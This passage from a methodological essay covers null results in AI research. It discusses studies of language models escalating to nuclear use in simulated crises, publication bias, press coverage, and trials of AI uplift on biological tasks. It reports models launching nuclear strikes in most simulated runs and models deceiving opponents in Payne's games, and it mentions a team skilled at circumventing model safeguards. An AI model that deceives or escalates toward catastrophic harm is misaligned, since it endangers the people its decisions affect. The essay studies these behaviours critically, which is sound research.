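| Touchent | Make the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

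Payne's rates are per game and include threats and accidents, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, but converting the units would not close the gap between 2 percent and 93 percent. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch would win immediately. Jensen and colleagues described a situation and asked for a recommendation. This difference fits League and Dawson's suggestion that a game's objectives drive escalation. It also counts against the idea that a menu of options is enough to cause escalation, since Jensen and colleagues used a menu too. Rivera and colleagues used a menu and also gave their nations conflicting goals, yet saw no nuclear use by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0 in 30 simulations each.

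Escalation also depends on the model. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond statements about nuclear weapons, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Across the nine models Touchent tested, the launch rate in the level version ranged from zero to 100 percent. The question of whether escalation comes from the model or the game may have no general answer, because the same goal can affect different models differently.

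Jensen and colleagues made the best use of their runs. They collected 380,560 responses but treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, averaging the answers within each scenario and calculating intervals by resampling whole scenarios. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. It averaged 31 percent when North Korea was making the decision and 10 percent when the United States was. If scenarios differ by 20 points, as in the earlier example, 76 scenarios give an interval of about ±5 points for each model. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that two team members wrote all the scenarios, so even the scenarios are not fully independent.

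Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the other five. These five null results are fairly precise because each scenario appeared both with and without the sentences, so it is reasonable to conclude that such sentences do not have a huge effect on those models.

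Touchent found no effect of language in five of the nine models, but four of those five launched in at least 83 percent of runs under every condition, leaving little room for an increase. Touchent acknowledges this and calls them ceiling models. The positive results have a different weakness. Touchent made 30 runs in each condition and compared them with Fisher's exact test, which shows that one Japanese text produced fewer launches than one English text. With only one translation per language, something about that translation could be the cause. A wargame with one room per arm has the same problem. The follow-up experiment reduces this concern, because asking Sonnet to reason in Japanese cut launches from 93 to 37 percent even when the rest of the prompt stayed in English.

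### The experiment that League and Dawson propose

League and Dawson want to find out which difference between their games and Payne's was responsible. They propose keeping one model version and one scenario fixed while varying whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether the game gives them a goal or lets them set one. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs.

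With 400 runs, 100 in each of the four combinations, the experiment would have 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points between games with and without a set goal, averaged over both kinds of move. To detect with the same power whether a goal matters more when there is also a menu, the goal's effect would have to differ by about 28 points between games with and without a menu. Effects as large as the gap between the two studies would be easy to detect.

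The result would apply to one model in one scenario. League and Dawson plan to extend it to other models in a later study, but they could also use more scenarios from the start without adding runs. Suppose the effect of a set goal varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one scenario, 400 runs would estimate the effect to within about 10 points, but would not show how much it might differ elsewhere. Spreading the same runs over 20 scenarios would estimate the average effect in crises of that kind to within about 14 points. The extra work would be writing the scenarios, and 76 are already available from Jensen and colleagues.

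Historical scenarios would need extra checks. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. If a model is repeating history, its runs will agree closely with one another, and a researcher who changed the conditions would find no effect because the model was not responding to them.

### Results from one model version

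Companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about escalation stays useful only if it also holds for the next version. There is little reason to assume it will. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged an escalation score of 20.9 and its successor, GPT-4, averaged 9.8. The Stanford comparison with human experts also found differences between successive OpenAI models. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models in the tournament soon, and they have. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested.

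A model can also change while keeping its name. Touchent ran every experiment on 1 March 2026 and warns that companies may update the models behind their online services without notice, so the same prompts might give different rates later. League and Dawson recommend storing a local copy of the model where possible. But the most advanced models, which governments may be most likely to use, are often available only through the companies' services.

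The number of models tested matters for the same reason as the number of scenarios. Touchent found that Japanese reduced launches in four of nine models, but three of those four were versions of Claude, so the effect appeared in models from two of the six providers.

Checking whether a result still holds after a model update takes much less work than producing it. A researcher can give the old and new versions the same scenarios and compare their answers scenario by scenario, as Miller recommends for any comparison of two models. Suppose a team does this with 76 scenarios, and the change in the rate of nuclear choices varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 90 percent interval for the average change would extend about 3 points to each side of the estimate. If the observed change was less than 2 points in either direction, the team could rule out an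 average shift of 5 points or more. The team would have to keep the old version available and repeat the test with every update.

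## Which null results get published and how they are reported

A team that tests each new version of a language model will often find that little has changed, and may see no reason to write that up. People who run wargames also decide which results to write up. Most readers learn of a result about AI and escalation only if researchers write it up, an editor or think tank accepts it, and journalists or later authors choose to repeat it. If these people favour one kind of result, the published evidence will be misleading even if every study is sound.

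### Results that researchers never write up

Publication bias is hard to measure because nobody knows how many unpublished studies exist. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) avoided this problem by tracking 221 survey experiments run through TESS, a US programme that puts researchers' questions to representative samples of American adults. TESS archives its studies, so Franco and colleagues could trace the unpublished ones. TESS also reviews proposals and requires adequate statistical power, so bad designs and small samples are unlikely to explain the null results.

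About 60 percent of the experiments that supported all or most of their hypotheses were published, compared with 20 percent of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before submission, because researchers wrote up about 95 percent of the strong results but only 35 percent of the null ones. Franco and colleagues had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, while their better studies with null results remained unpublished.

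Among the experiments that researchers wrote up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between the result and the chance of publication, and they concluded that the bias comes from authors. But this finding is itself a null result from a small sample. Their percentages imply that researchers wrote up only about 17 null results, and that about 57 percent of these were published, compared with 63 percent of the strong results. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 20 points in favour of null results to 32 points against them, so editors could also have been strongly biased against null results.

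Authors expect a penalty for null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked 480 economists to judge short descriptions of studies. One described an experiment that gave low-income students $8,000 towards college. Some economists read that this had raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others that it had raised it by 1.1 points. Both versions gave a standard error of 2.9 points, so the two results were equally precise.

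Across all the descriptions, the economists thought a study was 14 percentage points less likely to be published if its result was null. They also rated its quality 0.37 SD lower and its importance 0.33 SD lower. Journal editors and PhD students gave similar answers. The economists were predicting whether invented papers would be published, and only 3.4 percent of those invited took part, so the 14-point gap may not match what journals do. But expecting a penalty can be enough to stop researchers from submitting a null result.

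In a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results 1.27 SD less precise than significant results with the same standard errors. A reader who treats a null result from 29 players as proof of safety makes the opposite mistake, overestimating its precision. Reporting a confidence interval would help correct both mistakes.

The penalty for null results grew by another 6.3 points when the economists read that experts had predicted a large effect. Many scholars expect AI to affect escalation, so a null result from a large, precise study would be especially informative in this field, but it might also be harder to publish.

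### What selection does to small experiments

Suppose that researchers run 1,000 experiments the size of the CSIS wargames, with 14 and 15 independent players, and that AI really does raise escalation by 0.2 SD. About 78 experiments will find a significant increase, six will find a significant decrease and 916 will be null. What readers learn depends on which of these appear:

| What gets published | Number published | Share reporting that AI increases escalation | Average effect |
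|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 8% | 0.20 SD |
| 60% of significant results and 20% of null results | 234 | 20% | 0.28 SD |
| Only significant increases | 78 | 100% | 0.90 SD |
| Only null results | 916 | 0% | 0.15 SD |

The second row uses the publication rates that Franco and colleagues found. Combining the 234 published experiments would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.23 to 0.33 SD, which is narrow but excludes the true effect. Adding more studies would not correct this bias if they went through the same publication filter.

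The third row shows how low power exaggerates the effects in significant results. Publishing only the null results distorts the average much less, because most of the results were null. A reader who had all 916 estimates could average them and see that AI increases escalation, but one who had only 916 statements that AI made no significant difference would probably conclude that it does not.

### How the press covered one alarming study

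Payne's nuclear crisis games show how a result can change as people repeat it. The paper's title refers to "sophisticated reasoning", and the abstract opens with the models' deception and their ability to reason about an opponent's beliefs. Journalists were more interested in the nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is a typical headline, and Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* called the results "Skynet-level aggressive", after the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Futurism also wrote that at least one tactical nuclear weapon went off in 95 percent of the games, but Payne's count also includes threats to destroy cities.

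King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is confusing about how often tactical nuclear weapons were used. The headline is about threats, and the text says that crossing the tactical nuclear threshold was "less common", but Payne later says that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use. Both statements can be true if "less common" refers to individual moves and the 95 percent figure refers to whole games, but the announcement does not explain this.

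Later writers repeated the simplified version. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, quotes a New York Post headline that called AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts" and describes it as accurate. No humans played in Payne's games, so the games cannot support that comparison. Singer adds that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", although the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. Singer repeated this inflated number even while arguing that fears of AI launching nuclear weapons are overblown. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, listed the study in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards under the title *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), although every event in the study was simulated.

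Some coverage was more careful. The Jerusalem Post reported that the game's accident rule had caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* used the same fact in a deliberately odd headline to show how differently one could present Payne's data. Panda and Reddie consider Payne's paper more carefully qualified than most headlines about it.

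Calmer results have appeared mainly in specialist outlets. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and did not lead automatically to all-out war. League and Dawson's games without nuclear use appeared in War on the Rocks. This is only weak evidence that the press prefers alarming results, because League and Dawson had only a few runs and journalists had good reason to cover them less than a tournament of 21 games. A fair test would compare press coverage of many studies of similar quality, as Franco and colleagues did for publication.

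### Sponsors and unrecorded wargames

A reassuring result can be useful to a company that sells AI to militaries or a defence ministry that has decided to buy it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined similar pressures in American military wargaming generally in *Defense Analysis* (2023). Officials told GAO that contractors have a financial incentive to produce outcomes that favour the sponsor. Staff at one military command suspected an aerospace contractor of using a wargame to promote systems it sold. Some of the military's own wargamers may avoid results that would embarrass the sponsor or contradict senior leaders.

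Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and contractors told GAO that they separate their wargaming staff from the offices that sell equipment.

GAO's example concerns weapons purchases. Neither GAO nor the critics of AI wargaming, such as League and Dawson or Panda and Reddie, document a case in which a sponsor arranged or selected a null result about AI and escalation. The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because the public would not know if a sponsor withheld alarming results from a classified game.

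A commercial interest does not prove that a result is biased. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, worked with CSIS on the nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published (Scale AI, *Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). The results were not especially comforting, since every model sometimes chose a nuclear threat or strike. Foundations concerned about catastrophic risks also fund research in this area. They are among the funders that, Singer writes, have put millions of dollars into research on AI and nuclear war, along with the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which may have reasons to welcome good news about AI.

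Selective reporting is especially easy with language models because a researcher can try many prompts in an afternoon and report only one. Touchent reported both the version of the crisis in which Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and the version in which it usually did. A researcher who preferred either result could have published only that version without stating anything false.

Outsiders often cannot tell how many human wargames have been run. The Pentagon has had a wargaming repository since 2015, but its organisations do not have to contribute, and some of its wargaming officials did not know the repository existed. The army, the navy and other organisations keep records in separate systems. Some results are never recorded, according to GAO's report as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. GAO recommended common standards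 for sharing data and a master calendar of wargames. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no update on either recommendation.

Without a list of every game that was run, a reader cannot know whether a null result was the only result or one that someone chose to release. If AI raised escalation by 0.5 SD, a sponsor who ran four games of 29 players each would have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least three null results. Publishing only those three would look like consistent evidence that AI is harmless.

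### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose the outcome, the direction of a one-sided test or the equivalence margin after seeing the results. In a wargame with six comparisons, like the CSIS one, readers know which result deserves the most weight if the plan names one main outcome. A public plan also lets readers find out that a study was planned, even if its results never appear.

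It would be useful even for researchers who report everything. League and Dawson write that earlier studies had "primed" them to find escalation. They changed the game twice and stopped after the version that led to nuclear use. They describe all three versions, so readers can see that this result came only after two changes. If they had published only the last version, it would have looked like independent confirmation of Payne's result.

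Preregistration does not oblige anyone to publish. Registered reports come closer, because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

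A 96 percent rate of positive results is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80 percent power, only about 80 percent of the results would be positive. But the 52-point gap between standard and registered reports may overstate the bias, because researchers may prefer registered reports for testing risky ideas or checking findings they doubt.

A registered report cannot stop journalists from ignoring a null result, and it does not help with studies that researchers never submit. Franco and colleagues therefore wanted additional incentives, such as penalties from funders for researchers who do not write up their results.

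Both methods are harder to use for a single game with senior officials. The officials may be free on only one day, while a journal may take months to review a plan. Publishing the plan could reveal the scenario to the players, although the organisers could keep it sealed until the game is over. For a classified game, they could file the plan with an office independent of the sponsor. Many games are meant to explore a problem rather than test a hypothesis, and a detailed analysis plan would add little to those. Such a plan becomes important when the organisers intend to report a difference between arms, or the lack of one.

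### Open data and pooled analysis

Open data lets other people check how much a null result rules out. Anyone can recount Payne's games using a stricter definition of nuclear use, but readers of the web edition of the CSIS study cannot calculate any confidence intervals. Publishing every player's choices could identify people in a group of 29 officials, especially alongside their rank or career. Publishing the average, standard deviation and number of players for each arm would reveal much less about individuals, and would be enough for others to combine the results with those of other games.

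Pooling can turn several uninformative games into one useful result, as it did for the trials of clot-dissolving drugs. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD with 80 percent power would take about 27 games of 29 independent players. That assumes AI has the same effect in every game. If the effect varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.2 SD, the number rises to

2.8² × (0.37² + 0.2²) / 0.2² ≈ 35

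The first term in the brackets is the sampling variance of a single game, and the second is the variation between games. Most organisers would take many years to run 35 games, but several institutions could share the work if they agreed to use the same scenario and outcome scale.

Results from existing games are difficult to combine because the games tested different variables. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI, while Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of the players' own AI weapon, so an average of the two effects would have no clear meaning.

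The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, has set up an archive of unclassified, declassified and historical wargames, partly so that researchers can analyse many of them together. The archive also stores designs and data so that others can repeat a game. But it holds only the games it receives, so combining them could reproduce the bias in the second row of the table above. Correcting for that bias requires at least a count of the missing games. Militaries could publish this count without revealing any scenarios, and some already release more. By 2023, the US Marine Corps planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each game.

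## Null results in trials of AI help with biological tasks

Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have also had to interpret null results. In a typical trial, one group gets a language model and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Researchers call any gain from the model "uplift". Three such trials, published between January 2024 and February 2026, reported no significant uplift on their main measures. The trials differ widely in what they ruled out and in how carefully people described them.

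### RAND's 12 attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which 12 teams of three played malicious groups and wrote attack plans over seven weeks. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Experts scored the plans for viability from 1 to 9. The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the others, with a p-value of 0.64.

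Mouton and colleagues correctly counted 12 plans rather than 36 people, because teammates wrote their plans together. They also published every team's score, so readers can calculate the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores, which runs from about 1.25 points lower with a model to 0.8 points higher. With scores this spread out, an effect had to be at least about 1.4 points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

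The internet-only plans averaged 3.5, and a plan needed at least 7 to count as satisfactory. No average effect inside the interval would have raised the plans that far, so even this tiny trial ruled out the most alarming possibility for the models it tested. It did not rule out an improvement of most of a point, and an average is weak evidence about unusually capable teams. RAND later added a team skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and that team wrote the highest-scoring plan. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and it did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores. RAND credited the team's reading of published research rather than its model.

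The trial may also have been unable to detect a real effect. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the players' inexperience or the study's design could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

The published conclusions went further. The report concluded that attack planning was beyond the capability of existing models, and RAND announced that they "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" (quoted in Walsh 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Walsh thought this might be overstated because the trial covered only planning. It would be overstated even for planning, since the interval includes a moderate improvement.

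### OpenAI and the correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions on five tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 higher for experts with access to the model and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

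OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. It did not state that number, but five outcomes, five tasks and two groups would make 50. The table shows how the correction affects a comparison of 25 people with 25 others, using one-sided tests as OpenAI did. The second column assumes that the tests are independent and that the model has no effect.

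| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive without correction | Corrected threshold | Minimum detectable effect after correction | Power to detect 0.7 SD after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.7 SD | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 1.0 SD | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 1.1 SD | 27% |

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction for multiple comparisons. Marcus thought that the correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes with no clear hypothesis, and that this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

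Marcus is right that a trial with one main question needs one main test. But OpenAI's report lists five outcome measures without naming a main one, so a sceptic could reply that Marcus picked total accuracy after seeing that it was significant. OpenAI could have prevented most of this dispute by naming its main outcome in advance.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts passed a high score threshold with the model than without it, which Marcus compared to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent as coin flips are. If the group with the model happened to include slightly better biologists, all five comparisons would tend to favor that group. Marcus also pointed to a task on which four of 25 experts passed the threshold with the model and one of 25 without it. Fisher's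 exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35 for this difference, and Marcus singled out the most striking task, a practice that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms, but it also makes a reassuring null result easier to obtain. Researchers who measure more outcomes face a stricter threshold for each one, so they are more likely to miss a real effect. OpenAI wrote that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in tests of dangerous capabilities, and that its sample could reveal only very large effects. Equivalence tests reverse the incentive to measure more outcomes, because a researcher who claims that 50 effects are all negligible has to pass a test for each one.

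OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but a non-significant difference does not establish an upper limit. If the footnote refers to the experts and their one-sided p-value was just under 0.05, the 90 percent interval would run from about zero to 1.8 points out of ten, so the claim would hold only if a 1.8-point gain counts as mild. Later in the report, OpenAI interpreted its results as a sign that the model may help experts find information. An online post shared the study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which described a non-significant increase as no effect.

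Walsh also noted that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps, and so could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, the accuracy score would have hidden much of that help.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which tested whether people could carry out biological tasks, not just describe them. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used a language model.

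Four of the 77 participants with a model succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected, and only 6.6 percent of participants without a model succeeded. From that baseline, the success rate with a model would have had to be more than three times as high, at over 20 percent, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues put the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success at about 36 percent. Their calculation takes only the baseline rate from the data, not the effect, so it avoids the circularity that Hoenig and Heisey criticised in "observed power".

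Whether the result rules out a worrying effect depends on whether the effect is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 points lower with a model to 7 points higher. That rules out both the 22-point rise the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point rise that experts and skilled forecasters predicted in a companion survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the 2.1-fold increase the trial was designed to detect and the predicted 2.25-fold increase. So the trial does not rule out that AI could double the number of people able to do this work. The ratio may be the better guide outside the laboratory, where the baseline rate is probably different.

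Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model after seeing the results. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. This is useful evidence against a very large effect, although five tasks are a small sample to generalise from. A doubling is still possible, and because nobody had agreed beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, the upper limit of 2.62 can't show how far the effect is from a worrying level.

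Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons among the individual tasks, because each measured a separate skill. That is reasonable for a reader interested in one particular skill, but less so for one searching the list for a significant result. On one task, 69 percent of participants succeeded with a model and 55 percent without one (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would require a p-value below about 0.013, which neither result meets. Hong and colleagues still state in their discussion that access to a model improved performance on this task, partly because participants with a model completed it about six days sooner.

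The paper's abstract says the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, and that participants with a model did modestly better. The first claim is slightly too strong if a 2.6-fold increase would be substantial. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, is more accurate in saying that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

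A null result in the laboratory also does not rule out that language models help novices with other tasks. In another 2026 trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices solved problems at a computer, working for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.6 to 6.9).

### How newer models dated the results

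RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and did not name them, so readers cannot tell how much later models have improved on them. RAND warned that its conclusion might not last, and at the end of 2025 it published a paper that reached the opposite one, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey argue largely from past cases, not from a repeat of the trial with newer models, and they warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security.

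The laboratory trial started to go out of date while it was still running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, when four of the 39 sessions were left. When Hong and colleagues published their results six months later, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. They put "Mid-2025" in the title and warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

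*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the participants' conversations and notebooks and suggests that the models' age mattered. In one task, participants had to make choices at a computer before starting the practical work. The original data listed 56 people in the language-model arm as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct combination in their final attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

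Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is untested, and people who receive correct advice may still fail at the practical work. But the corrected mistakes are a specific reason not to apply the 2025 null result to current models.

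Question-and-answer tests are much quicker to update than trials, but they can overstate how much AI helps with laboratory work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but it did not produce a detectable rise in task completion. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomised trials about every six months to check the results of such tests. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

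### What carries over to crisis experiments

Most human wargames on AI vary a few lines in a briefing, while the biology trials gave people working language models. Crisis researchers could do the same by randomly giving some wargame teams a real AI adviser. They could also record how teams use it, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial, where participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day and 40 percent never uploaded an image. A null result is easier to interpret when readers can see how much participants used the AI.

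Wargame studies could also easily use blind assessment. Experts could score written crisis plans from all the arms in a mixed order, with any mention of AI removed so that they don't know which teams had it. Collecting forecasts in advance takes little effort and shows which expectations a null result contradicts. Larger pilot studies would help researchers estimate baseline rates. The laboratory trial lost most of its statistical power because its planners guessed the baseline rate badly, and a wargame that counts nuclear strikes could easily have the same problem.

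Recording partial progress transfers less well to studies of escalation. Participants with a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a pattern that didn't show up in the count of completed workflows. In the laboratory, people have to pass the steps in order, so getting further is progress. But experts in the Carnegie study pointed out that a crisis can skip steps. Also, a team that puts its forces on alert may be moving towards war or trying to prevent it.

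The one-sided tests suit biology trials better than studies of crises. In biology, the fear is that AI makes people more capable, so the direction of harm is obvious. Newer models are usually more capable, so a trial that finds no uplift today may find some next year. But a newer model could make a crisis either more or less dangerous, so readers can't infer from an old null result about escalation which way the effect has changed.

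Large samples are easier to recruit for biology trials than for wargames in some respects, but not in all. Hong and colleagues could recruit students because they wanted to study novices, and each participant worked alone. Heads of government, whose decisions wargames try to simulate, are much scarcer and decide with their advisers. But OpenAI kept its trial small partly to limit how many people saw dangerous information, and the organisers of an unclassified wargame about imaginary countries seldom have that reason to stop at 29 players.

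## What a study should show before it claims that AI has no effect on escalation

How much evidence researchers need before they write "no effect" depends partly on how harmful two possible mistakes would be. A ministry may adopt a system that helps to start a war because it wrongly believes AI leaves crises unchanged, or turn down a system that would have caught a false alarm because it wrongly believes AI makes crises worse.

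### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the consequences of a mistake should influence what a scientist concludes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they have to. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that how sure they need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". People should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

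A short calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose that wrongly treating AI as harmless would cost H, and wrongly holding it back would cost B. Treating it as harmless has the lower expected cost only if the probability that it is harmless is greater than

H / (H + B)

If H is 19 times B, the probability that AI has no effect has to exceed 95 percent. If a reader starts out thinking that no effect and an effect of 0.5 SD are equally likely, a null result from 29 players raises the probability of no effect to only about 56 percent. That is enough only if H is no more than about 1.3 times B. Raising the probability above 95 percent would take about 13 such games, all with null results, or about 80 if the alternative is an effect of 0.2 SD.

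The usual statistical conventions already imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss, although researchers seldom discuss this. With a 5 percent significance threshold and 80 percent power, a study has a 20 percent chance of missing the effect it was designed to find, four times its chance of reporting an effect when none exists. In a game with 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, and a true effect of 0.5 SD, a miss is 15 times as likely as a false alarm. Researchers could loosen the threshold until the two errors were equally likely, but each would then occur about 34 percent of the time. Reducing both requires a better experiment, usually one with more players.

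### Whether values belong in the findings

Critics of Rudner replied that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 percent, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis good enough. This answer is the weaker part of his argument, because a researcher can publish a confidence interval without knowing how readers will use it, and readers with different stakes can draw different conclusions from the same interval. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise governments.

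Researchers make choices that risk error long before they report a result, and politicians do not see those choices. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates this with a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in rats. Over 12 years, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A contractor assembled the last group at the request of the paper industry. Its seven members could not agree, so they settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin. A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss some cancers, and a regulator who receives only the totals cannot undo that choice.

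Crisis researchers make the same kind of choice when they decide which actions count as escalation. Douglas points out that hiding the groups from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, partly because most of the doubtful growths were in the rats given the higher doses. AI wargames could have a similar imbalance, because a decision to let a machine fire without approval is hard to classify and can occur only in an arm that has such a machine. If researchers decide it is not escalation, they lower the total for that arm alone.

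The dioxin study also shows how a small sample can miss an effect. It had 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in 1 percent of rats that would otherwise have stayed healthy, there was a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it caused no cancers among the 50. Douglas describes critics who objected that the dose might have appeared safe only because the study used too few rats to detect harm.

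The objection to Rudner is right that researchers should publish the interval and let readers judge how harmful an error would be. But a researcher who claims "no effect" also implies that readers can disregard the possibility of one. That researcher has already judged how harmful an error would be, and should explain why.

### A rule for claims of "no harm"

Peterman (1990), in *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management*, reported on papers about fisheries and aquatic science that had failed to reject a null hypothesis. Of these, 98 percent did not give the study's power, and 52 percent drew conclusions as if the null hypothesis were true. In these fields, a missed effect could mean that a fish stock collapsed or an effluent kept doing damage. Peterman proposed requiring industry to demonstrate safety instead of requiring regulators to demonstrate harm.

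In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (1994), M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues, including Peterman, worked out what this could require in Canadian law. A company that wanted to discharge a substance would have to test it under a wide range of conditions, find no harm in any test, and show that every test had high power, such as 95 percent, to detect a specified amount of harm. If power was lower than that, they wrote, nobody should take a claim of harmlessness seriously. Their power calculation uses an effect chosen for its importance, so it avoids the circularity of "observed power".

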